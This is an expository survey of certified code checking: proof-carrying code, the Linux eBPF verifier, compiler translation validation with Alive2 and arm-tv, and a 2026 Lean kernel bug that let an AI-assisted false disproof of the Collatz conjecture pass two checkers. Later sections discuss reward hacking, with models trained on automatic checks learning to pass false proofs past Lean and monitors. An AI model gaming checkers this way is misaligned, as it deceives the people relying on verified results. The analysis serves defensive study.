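Appel and colleagues give a higher total of 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, apparently because they also count the software that supports running programs. They cite a study of early web browsers that ran Java, which found about one security bug in every 3,000 lines. At that rate, 26,000 lines would contain about nine such bugs and 2,668 lines about one. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that even the smaller checker needed careful reading.

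They also designed the checker to resist an attacker who studies a copy of it, finds a bug and constructs a false proof that exploits it. The checker therefore uses no library functions except two basic operating-system calls, one to read its input and one to stop. A compiler could also insert a hidden flaw, but the checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read.

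The proofs could also go through a second, independent checker called Twelf. Appel and colleagues had never seen Twelf accept an invalid proof in several years of use, though nobody had tried to trick it in this way. They had no second version of the other 70% or so of the trusted lines, which describe the logic, the processor and the meaning of safety.

According to Wu, a safety proof in the first version could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Wu and colleagues at Princeton solved this by returning to typing rules, this time with a proof that the rules are sound. The supplier sends the rules and the proof, and the host checks the proof once. After that, each program needs only short type annotations, which the host checks using the proved rules. The trusted base grew by 366 lines, to 3,034.

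The proof of the rules is about 165,000 lines long, including comments, and Wu describes it as nearly complete. While refining the rules, the researchers "routinely" found and fixed mistakes that could have let unsafe programs through. The prototype compiled a core part of the language ML that left out exceptions and text strings.

### Why most software ships without proofs

Software companies did not adopt proof-carrying code as a normal way to distribute programs. They relied instead on digital signatures, sandboxes and bytecode verifiers, which were easier to apply to existing software.

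A *digital signature* shows who supplied a program and that nobody has altered it since. Necula and Lee note that a supplier can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one. But signatures take little computation and work for any program in any language.

A *sandbox* lets untrusted code run but limits what it can reach. Operating systems do this by giving each program its own memory, and software fault isolation does it within a single program by inserting checks into the code. Neither method needs a proof, but switching between separate memories takes time, and Necula and Lee cite an overhead of up to 20% for inserted checks when code interacts often with its host. Both methods also protect whole regions of memory, so they are ill-suited to rules like the one about the tag and the data word.

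A *bytecode verifier* is closer to proof-carrying code. Java compilers translate programs into *bytecode*, a language for an imaginary machine, and the user's computer checks that the bytecode uses every value according to its type. A textbook chapter also called *Proof-Carrying Code* treats this as a form of proof-carrying code, because type declarations in the bytecode help the host verify it. One Java verifier for small devices requires the supplier to include loop invariants. In that sense, a simple version of proof-carrying code, with types instead of explicit proofs, reached millions of users.

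Bytecode verifiers have larger trusted bases, however. As Wu notes, the computer usually compiles verified bytecode into machine code before running it, and an error in this second compiler can make a safe program unsafe. Appel and colleagues report that Java systems of the time had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of trusted code.

The rules also had gaps. The 1997 report *Java is not type-safe* describes an attack that used two classes with the same name, loaded by different parts of the system. The attacker could get an object of one class into a variable meant for the other, so that the program treated the object according to the wrong definition.

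Proof-carrying code was feasible for large compilers. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) showed that a complex optimising compiler could produce machine code whose safety a host could verify. The more likely obstacle was that suppliers had little reason to do the extra work. Unlike the developers of SAT solvers, they had no competition rule to follow and no single proof format, and every combination of language, processor and policy needed new work. Bytecode and run-time checks also already gave users much of the benefit for the policies that compilers could prove automatically, which were mostly type and memory safety.

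### The Linux eBPF verifier

The problem that Necula and Lee started with arose again in Linux. Since 2014, programs have been able to install code in the kernel using *eBPF*, an extended version of the Berkeley Packet Filter. People use it for network filtering, performance measurement and security monitoring. The supplier sends bytecode without a proof, so a verifier in the kernel has to determine whether the code is safe.

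The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values that each register can hold. If a program reads entry i of an array with 16 entries, the verifier must prove that i is between 0 and 15. It rejects a safe program when its estimated range is too wide, and programmers often have to rewrite correct code until it passes. It can also accept a dangerous program if the estimate is too narrow.

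Errors of the second kind have occurred repeatedly. In 2020 Manfred Paul used one at the hacking contest Pwn2Own to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. The verifier had miscalculated the range of values a register could hold after certain 32-bit operations, so it accepted a program that could read and write outside its permitted memory. After several such bugs, major Linux distributions stopped letting ordinary users load eBPF programs by default. The verifier has grown to more than 20,000 lines of C, about as large as the part of SpecialJ that Appel set out to eliminate.

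In 2025 Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich proposed bringing proofs back to this setting. When the verifier's estimated range is too wide for it to accept a program, the kernel produces a condition that would justify a narrower range. A logic solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and the kernel checks it. This lets the kernel accept more safe programs without doing the difficult reasoning itself. The method does not replace the rest of the verifier, so an error elsewhere in the range calculations could still let an unsafe program through.

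Language models, which wrote parts of IsaGraphLib, could also reduce the work suppliers put into proofs, but that wouldn't make it easier to decide what the policy should require.

### What the safety policies left out

The safety policies used in practice mostly covered memory and types. A packet filter that satisfied Necula and Lee's policy could still discard every packet the user wanted. A Java program can pass every type check and still delete the user's files if the user has given it permission.

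Necula and Lee expected richer policies to follow, such as limits on resource use or a rule that a program must release every lock it takes. Their method can express these policies and even a full specification of what a program should compute, but the supplier then has to prove the program correct, which is much harder than proving that it stays within its memory. The next section covers compilers that are checked on every run, which aim at part of this stronger guarantee by showing that the compiled program does the same thing as its source code.

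A policy also depends on its model of the processor. Necula and Lee left caches and timing out of their abstract machine because they considered such details irrelevant to the tasks at hand and thought a complete model would be hard to trust. In January 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which exploit caches and timing. A modern processor guesses which way a program will go and executes instructions early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the instructions leave traces in the cache, and an attacker can recover secret data by measuring how long later reads take. Google's Project Zero demonstrated one of these attacks with an eBPF program that the Linux verifier had accepted. The program let an ordinary user read kernel memory, even though it never read outside its permitted memory in the verifier's model.

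## Translation validation: checking each run of a compiler

Necula and Lee's safety proofs show that a compiled program stays within its memory, but the program can still compute the wrong result. *Translation validation* addresses this gap by comparing the compiled program with the original after each run of the compiler. A checker called a *validator* tries to prove that the two match. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

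Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced translation validation under that name in 1998. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), they demonstrated it on the translation of a single program into C from Signal, a language for control systems. The method also suits other translators, including program verifiers that turn programs into logical formulas.

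In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) validated individual runs of LLVM because they judged it impractical to prove the whole compiler correct. LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++ at the time, and hundreds of people were changing it.

Validation can also extend a proof about source code to machine code. Researchers had proved the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel correct, but its users still had to trust the C compiler. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein reduced the need for that trust by validating the kernel's translation into ARM machine code.

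### When a compiled program matches its source

Validators test for *refinement*, which means that the compiled program does only things that the source program allows. Requiring both programs to give the same result on every input would be too strict for languages such as C, which have *undefined behaviour*. This means that for some operations, such as dividing by zero, the language doesn't define what happens. Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster.

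Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement for functions in LLVM's *intermediate representation* (IR), the language in which LLVM optimises programs before producing machine code. The requirement depends on what the source function does with a given input:

- If it triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, the compiled function may do anything.
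- If it returns *poison*, a special value that stands for an undefined result, the compiled function may return anything but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If it returns an ordinary value, the compiled function must return the same value, again without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

Suppose a program tests whether x + 1 > x, where x is an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, and the compiler replaces the test with "true". If addition wraps around, 127 + 1 gives −128, so the original test is false for x = 127 and the replacement is invalid.

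C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a C compiler can mark the addition with the `nsw` ("no signed wrap") flag. With this flag, 127 + 1 gives poison, and the comparison that uses the result is poison too. The replacement may return anything in that case, including "true". For the other 255 values of x, both versions return "true", so the optimisation is valid. The reverse replacement would be invalid, because it would turn "true" into poison when x is 127.

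*Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every step of a compilation is a refinement, the whole compilation is too. A validator can therefore check optimisations one at a time.

### Three designs for a validator

In 2000 George Necula built a validator for the GCC compiler that worked out how the original and optimised versions of a program corresponded, without help from the compiler. It ran both versions with symbols in place of numbers, then solved constraints to find which variables matched. It assumed that every branch in the optimised program came from a branch in the original, and that matching variables were equal. A correct optimisation that broke either assumption could cause a false alarm. *Crellvm* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports that two later validators for LLVM failed on about 20% of translations,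 and that most of these failures were probably false alarms.

An alternative is to have the compiler explain its changes. Martin Rinard and colleagues called this *credible compilation*. The compiler becomes a certifying algorithm that supplies a proof with each translation. For example, suppose a program contains these two lines, with other code between them:

```
x := a + 1
...
y := x + 2
```

The compiler replaces the second line with `y := a + 3`. Its proof contains the claim that x = a + 1 remains true between the two lines, and the name of the rule for combining the constants. The checker confirms that the first line makes the claim true and that no line in between makes it false. It then applies the rule to show that both versions give y the same value.

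Kang and colleagues added such proofs to LLVM. For two major optimisations, this took 213 and 440 lines of C++, about 40% as much code as the parts of the optimiser that the proofs covered. They then compiled 5.3 million lines of C and checked 2.2 million translation steps. The checker accepted 74% of the steps, and 26% used features it didn't support. The remaining 463 failed, all because of bugs in LLVM.

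The project found four bugs that had gone unnoticed for seven or eight years. One of them had affected the standard benchmarks many times, but tests missed it because later stages of the compiler never turned the mistake into a wrong result. Checking the proofs took almost 700 times as long as the optimisations, so the system suited compiler developers better than everyday compilation.

The third design adds a proof that the validator is correct. Kang and colleagues proved their checker sound in Coq. The checker has about 3,000 lines, and the proof has about 19,000. While writing the proof, they found several bugs in the checker. They also found one of the four LLVM bugs when they could not prove a rule in the checker, because they had copied a faulty assumption into it from the optimiser. However, they verified only nine of the 221 rules, and most of the unverified rules concern arithmetic.

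CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, uses verified validators for some of its optimisations. One of them checks *register allocation*, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few registers. Finding a good allocation is hard, but it is easier to check that no value overwrites another that the program still needs. The allocator can therefore use any method, and only its validator needs a proof. Researchers have built similar validators for reordering instructions and for overlapping successive passes of a loop. Each handles a single kind of optimisation, which makes it easier to verify than a general validator.

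### Alive2

Alive2 is a validator for LLVM that works without hints or changes to the compiler. It translates both versions of a function into a logical formula that can be true only if some input violates refinement. The SMT solver Z3 searches for such an input. Alive2 reports a counterexample if Z3 finds one and accepts the optimisation if Z3 proves that none exists.

Lopes and colleagues aimed for no false alarms, even if this meant missing some bugs. Alive2 limits how many times it follows each loop and how much time and memory it uses. If a function uses an LLVM feature that Alive2 doesn't fully support, Alive2 usually treats the feature as though it could do anything. It then reports a bug only if the counterexample doesn't depend on that feature.

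Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's unit tests. These tests compare the text of the optimised code with what LLVM's developers expected, and LLVM almost always passed them. Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of them came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool runs them, and LLVM's developers already knew about some of the others. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication.

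One bug affected a program that added four 8-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, from left to right. To do two additions at once, LLVM computed a + c and b + d, then added the results, keeping the `nsw` flag on every addition. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within range. But a + c is 200, which exceeds 127, so the optimised program returns poison instead of 0. The developers fixed this by dropping the flag, so that the additions wrap round and the result is 0 again.

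Alive2 was less successful at validating whole applications. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, its optimisations produced about 12,200 changed versions of functions. Alive2 validated 19% of them and found violations in 38 versions. It ran out of time on about 17%, and 62% used features it did not support.

### What bounded checking can miss

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and ignoring longer runs. With a limit of 64, it cannot detect an error that first appears on the 65th pass. Raising the limit can expose more errors, but it makes the formulas larger and causes more checks to run out of time. Some optimisations need a high limit for the check to be useful. If LLVM combines 32 passes of a loop into one, Alive2 has to follow 64 passes of the original to cover two passes of the optimised version.

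Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, randomly chosen from other people's reports, and it found 29. One of the seven it missed required about 65,000 passes through a loop, and another involved an infinite loop. The other five were unrelated to the loop limit. Alive2 assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the called function can get their addresses.

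Alive2's trusted base includes its own 23,000 lines of C++, Z3 and the part of LLVM that reads IR. During the project, Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs in Z3. If Z3 wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, Alive2 accepts a faulty optimisation.

Lopes and colleagues use "soundness" to mean that every alarm is real. A checker is usually called sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and Alive2 is deliberately unsound in that sense. This is reasonable for finding bugs, because a false alarm wastes a developer's time, while a missed bug leaves the compiler no worse than before. It is a weaker basis for accepting code from an untrusted solver, because a missed error then means accepting wrong code.

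### The validator for the ARM backend

Alive2 compares programs in IR, but processors run machine code. LLVM's *backends*, the parts that produce machine code, contain about a million lines of C++. Berger and colleagues built a validator, arm-tv, for the backend for 64-bit ARM processors, which most smartphones use. Arm-tv translates the machine code back into IR and uses an extended version of Alive2 to compare the result with the original IR.

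One bug involved a program that replaced one of 16 bytes in memory, at a position calculated at run time. Under LLVM's rules, a position above 15 makes all 16 bytes poison, so the compiled program may put any values in them but must not change other memory. The backend added the position to the starting address and wrote a byte there, so a large position would overwrite unrelated memory. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code uses the remainder after dividing the position by 16, which is always in range.

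Between 2022 and 2025, Berger and colleagues reported 45 bugs that made the compiler produce wrong code, and developers have fixed 39. The researchers found most of the bugs by running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. They found none in 87,738 functions from a standard benchmark suite, although about 40% of those checks ran out of time. Only 3.1% of checks ran out of time on LLVM's unit tests, which are mostly smaller. The results suggest that the backend rarely fails on ordinary code, but large functions remain hard to check.

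The trusted base is also large. Translating machine code back into IR produces long, awkward code, so arm-tv simplifies it with LLVM's own optimiser. A few alarms came from bugs in that optimiser. Berger and colleagues first tried to avoid depending on it, but the alternative was more complicated and less effective.

They also needed a model of the processor. They wrote one by hand for about 1,400 instructions, using a 4,000-page manual, and found many bugs in the model. They derived a second model from ARM's machine-readable specification, and it was almost entirely correct from the start.

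### Disagreements about what programs mean

A validator needs an exact definition of the language, but LLVM's definition is an English document, the Language Reference. LLVM's `select` instruction returns one of two values depending on a condition. Lopes and colleagues found that the Language Reference didn't specify what happens if the value that isn't chosen is poison. There were at least five possible answers, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones.

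For example, LLVM replaced "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". These agree for ordinary values, but if x is false and y is poison, the first gives false, under the meaning that Alive2 uses, and the second gives poison. Such disagreements had caused LLVM to produce wrong machine code. To fix them, the developers first had to agree on what `select` should mean, then change the Language Reference and every part of LLVM that assumed a different meaning.

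Lopes and colleagues wrote or contributed to eight patches to the LLVM Language Reference. They insisted only that LLVM follow a consistent definition, even if it wasn't their own. In at least one case, its developers rejected the meaning that the researchers had assumed when reporting bugs.

The most troublesome feature was `undef`, a value that can differ each time a program uses it. If `a` is `undef`, `a + a` can be odd, because the two uses of `a` can have different values. Forty-three of the 121 violations in the unit tests involved optimisations that were incorrect when a value was `undef`. Liao and colleagues report that LLVM has since deprecated `undef`, which simplifies both the specification and the compiler.

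The ARM project found a similar conflict over how a function receives a true-or-false argument. LLVM and ARM's standard for function calls had different rules for filling the unused bits of the register. Two modes of the backend also followed different rules, and arm-tv used the same rule as one of the modes. The developers chose the other rule, so Berger and colleagues had to change arm-tv too. They still don't have a complete list of the rules that arm-tv should check.

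### Optimisations written by AI

Language models can rewrite code to make it faster, and translation validation can check the result without examining the model. LLM-Vectorizer rewrites loops to process several values at once and checks the results with Alive2. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 accepts 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs. The rest may include correct rewrites that Alive2 couldn't verify. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that limited and unreliable verification keeps compilers from making full use of AI-written optimisations.

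In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), when Alive2 rejects the model's output, the model tries again with information about the failure. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) uses Alive2's verdicts as part of the reward when training a small model. Such training could also reward incorrect rewrites whose errors appear only beyond the limits of Alive2's checks, since Alive2 accepts them.

Weaker checks let many errors through. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one AI optimisation system had accepted. They also cite a system that combined a bounded checker with a language model as judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

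AI can also write the proofs. Liao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to prove or disprove that LLVM's own optimisations were refinements, and Lean checked each result. Their system, Trivet, settled 147 of 148 cases. It accepts a proof only if the model has left the theorem and both programs unchanged, filled every gap and used only standard axioms.

Trivet proved all 30 of the valid optimisations that had fixed number sizes and no loops, while Alive2 proved 20. Liao and colleagues chose half of these because Alive2 couldn't settle them within ten seconds, so the comparison favours Trivet. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per case and Trivet took about eight minutes on average. Trivet can also prove some loops correct for any number of passes, whereas Alive2 checks them only up to a bound. So far Trivet handles only integer calculations and simple loops that the compiler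 replaces with loop-free code.

Ye and colleagues had AI agents write faster versions of small functions in Lean, along with proofs that each version gives the same results as the original on every valid input. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. One agent replaced a search that doubled in size with each extra item in a list. Its new version filled in a table instead and ran more than 4,000 times faster. Lean checked the proofs in a fresh copy of the code, so the agents couldn't change the original function or add an axiom to make the proof easier.

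The proofs show only that the new function behaves like the old one, so any bug in the old function will also be in the new one.

### Code translated by AI

For larger applications, Ye and colleagues first had agents translate existing programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and checked the translations by testing. Across 40 programs, the translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. In 17 of the translated programs, the agents then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. Those proofs connect the faster functions only to the Lean translations, so they don't rule out mistakes made during translation. The optimised programs were still about seven times slower than the originals.

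Many projects use AI to translate C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *RustAssure* (2025) translated five C programs and compared the original and translated functions by running them with symbols instead of particular inputs. About 90% of the functions became Rust code that compiled, and 72% of those, or about 65% of the original functions, produced equivalent return values.

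*Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs for the Linux kernel from C to Rust. It counts a translation as successful only if a formal check shows that the Rust program is equivalent to the C original. According to the paper, most earlier AI translators relied on tests, and one that used a bounded formal check could not handle programs with complex data structures.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) shows that the translators' own checks can be unreliable. For 11 of 34 translators that use language models, the original C and the Rust translations had been released in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and compared every output, ignoring differences on inputs where the C program had undefined behaviour.

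All 11 had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, including 93 outright errors on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. In 81 of these cases, the check had never compared the programs on an input that exposed the defect. In three others, it had used such an input but compared only part of the output. Only one of the 34 projects reported testing its check.

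## Proof assistants and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Liao and colleagues could let a language model write proofs about compilers because Lean checked each one. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In July 2026 Lean accepted a proof of a false statement, and so did a second checker written by a different programmer in a different language.

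### How a kernel limits what users must trust

Much of a proof assistant helps users find proofs. Small programs called *tactics* fill in steps, automatic provers search for longer arguments, and AI models now write whole proofs. All of these may contain errors. They pass their results to the *kernel*, a much smaller program that checks every step, and only the kernel can accept a theorem.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Here is a short theorem:

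```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

It states that if A and B are both true, then so are B and A. The assumption `h` is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and the last part of the line returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. The returned pair is called a *proof term*, and it serves as the certificate. The kernel works out that `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A, so the pair proves "B and A", as required. If a faulty tactic had returned `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the kernel would have found a proof of A in place of a proof of B and rejected the pair.

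The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started the first system of this kind, Automath, in the late 1960s. Its users wrote proofs out in full so that a short program could check them. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a simple, separate program can check.

Robin Milner's LCF system, from the 1970s, made it unnecessary to store the proofs. Milner designed a programming language, ML, with a protected type for theorems called `thm`. Code can create a value of this type only by calling functions that correspond to the rules of logic, though it can call them in any order. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Not storing proofs also had a practical benefit, because large ones "tended to clog up the working space", according to the preface to the 1979 book on LCF, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks =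 Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012). Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow Milner's design, while Rocq and Lean build proof terms.

### Lean's kernel and the checkers outside it

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013. Its main kernel is written in C++. The *elaborator*, which turns a user's text into proof terms, is outside the trusted base, and users can reprogram it. Mathematicians can therefore add their own notation, but someone could also use this to deceive a reader. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post by two formal-methods practitioners, describes how a Lean file can change what the word `theorem` does, replace the program that reads commands, or alter files on the user's disk.

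Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It processes the untrusted file in a sandbox and exports the definitions and proof terms as plain data, with no code to run. It then compares the exported theorem with the one the user asked for and has the kernel check the proof. Independently written checkers can read the same data. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that this checker could check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and was 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel.

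### The disproof and the fix

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture has been famous for decades, and computer searches have never found an exception.

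On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a repository containing a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar had produced the proof with the help of AI. It did not contain `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug as issue 14576. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the developers posted a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

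De Moura traces the error to how the kernel handles *nested inductive types*. The definition of such a data type uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree's branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel skipped part of its type checking for some of these definitions. De Moura calls this a programming mistake and sees no flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but lacked an unrelated one. The proof exploited both bugs by putting something the old nanoda would accept into the part that Lean's kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix appeared a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it.

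Lean's elaborator would have rejected the faulty definition too, but the proof bypassed it by passing the definition directly to the kernel. The wrong typing rule in SpecialJ was similar, in that no correct compiler would have exposed it. Some people proposed restricting the features that let users bypass the elaborator. De Moura considers this misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly, and the kernel's soundness must not depend on an untrusted component to reject bad definitions.

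### Three explanations for the timing

It seems odd that one proof combined two unrelated bugs that became known within about a week of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested a third explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel bug.

There is good evidence that models had reached that level. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the repository, Lean (2026) had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and the results led to six further fixes. People who gain access to such models at about the same time will tend to report bugs at about the same time.

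That doesn't settle whether Kumar's model found the nanoda bug itself or used an existing report. If it used a report, it had to find only one new flaw. That possibility may be more worrying for users, because every public bug report would then help attackers target anyone who hasn't updated. The developers now track nanoda daily so that their public version of comparator includes each fix.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether AI models cheat on their own initiative. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof assistant with a verified kernel that Kumar had helped write. Breitner wrote in December, in *Riemann con leche* (2026), that the only agents Breitner had seen trying to exploit Lean bugs were ones that somebody had explicitly asked to. Breitner had also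 seen "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky, but named none.

### What a second checker adds

Namjoshi and Zuck recommended giving the same certificate to several checkers. This works well against honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, only one faulty proof in a million gets past both.

This calculation changes when a solver searches for any proof that the checkers will accept. The solver needs one flaw in each checker and a way to use both flaws in the same proof. The flaws can be completely different, as they were in the Collatz disproof. A second checker adds roughly the work of finding another flaw and combining the two, which is useful protection but far less than a factor of a thousand.

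A solver can also test its proofs in advance, because a kernel's check uses no secret information. Anyone can download Lean, nanoda and the other checkers, try millions of candidate proofs in private and submit only one that passes them all. In Freivalds' test, by contrast, the checker keeps its random vector secret until the solver has committed to an answer.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Nanoda had failed too. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere on a trailer but that doesn't start when the first car breaks down.

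De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and gives some evidence on the other side. Nanoda caught every mistake found with OpenAI's AI. Lean (2026) lists one of them as a soundness bug that also affected exported proofs, so comparator would have been vulnerable to it without a second checker. Nanoda missed the Collatz disproof only because the copy used was out of date. These were tests after the fact, though, so Paulson's remark about catches in real use may still be true.

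Checkers written in different languages can still share a bug if code was copied from one to the other. Lean4lean, written in Lean, had the same bug as the official C++ kernel because Carneiro had copied the relevant method from it, so running both would have given no protection here.

Anyone can recheck an exported proof years later with checkers that didn't exist when the solver wrote it, so the solver couldn't have tried its proofs on them beforehand. Later rechecking helps mathematicians, who can withdraw a theorem, more than someone who has already acted on the answer.

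### A bet on the next false proof

Two programs accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but it didn't fool people for long. Reviewers and Claude could both see that it was a cheat. The two practitioners, who sign as Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether a more convincing false proof will appear within a year. Max wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result, the proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

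Max's case rests on how AI companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results that pass a test, and models trained this way have repeatedly learned to cheat. Lean is an attractive test because it checks proofs automatically. A model that got a false proof past both Lean and the company's monitors would get the reward, and the training would strengthen whatever behavior produced the proof. Max and Thomas both worry that this would produce models skilled at deceiving people.

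Thomas, who writes and reviews code for Mathlib, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people will spot the results quickly. A false proof that gets past the kernel tends to fail other kinds of inspection. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean text would produce an error message. He admits that small tricks hidden in very large proofs are a serious concern, since models can now produce 100 million lines of code.

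The bet also covers proofs of a subtly wrong statement, which Lean can accept even if it has no bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends several tests, described in the next section, before anyone relies on an AI-written proof.

### Kernel bugs before 2026

Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, which had regular soundness bugs. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who have verified a checker for much of Rocq's logic, put the average at one critical bug a year. Carneiro blames the kernel's many features and the ways they interact for the bugs.

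The simpler design seemed to work for a while. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 then added features to the kernel for speed, including arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested inductive types, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro calls this a cautionary tale about trying to do better than an earlier system "through sheer force of will".

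Isabelle keeps such features out of its kernel. It starts from a few axioms and derives data types and recursive functions from them, so a mistake in the derivation can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson compares this to Bertrand Russell's preference for honest toil over the theft of postulating what one wants. He estimates that Isabelle has had few soundness bugs and that HOL Light and HOL4 have had even fewer.

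Isabelle has had a serious flaw too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that it accepted a circular pair of definitions that led to a contradiction. Let c be a truth value, and let T be a type whose members are "true" and c. Define c as the statement that T has more than one member. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Some users argued that this was no worse than other ways of tricking the software, but Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's main developers, wrote that it "endangers the very core of what we are doing", as Kubota recalled on the Isabelle mailing list. The developers later made Isabelle reject such definitions.

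Lean's bugs came much faster in 2026. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed soundness bugs and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, affected exported proofs. To exploit the other three, an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already fake a proof in cruder ways.

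People found more bugs that summer because they had better tools and looked harder, so these figures don't show that Lean's kernel got worse. Breitner notes that other proof assistants had a similar spike. The figures suggest that the earlier records showed few bugs partly because people had searched so little. Most users of a proof assistant are trying to prove something true, and they seldom write the strange definitions that expose a missing check.

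### Proofs about the kernels themselves

Carneiro lists three ways to prevent kernel errors: testing, writing a second kernel independently, and proving the kernel correct. Testing catches few soundness bugs, because they usually occur in cases the programmer never thought of.

Researchers had proved smaller kernels correct before. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes such a proof for Milawa, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 2,000 lines. The proof extends to the machine code of the Lisp system that runs Milawa. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light.

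Lean's logic is harder to handle. Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that it is consistent, assuming the standard axioms of set theory and the existence of certain very large sets. While formalising that work for lean4lean, Carneiro found an error in the proof of a related theorem, that an expression has essentially one type. The consistency result still holds because it can be proved without that theorem, but verifying the checker requires some version of it. When the Collatz disproof appeared, lean4lean's verification did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura expects that finishing this part would have exposed the bug.

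On 30 July, two days after the bug report, Breitner asked Claude for a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory. Justifying every run, rather than proving the checker correct once, resembles translation validation, which checks each run of a compiler. The new version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks.

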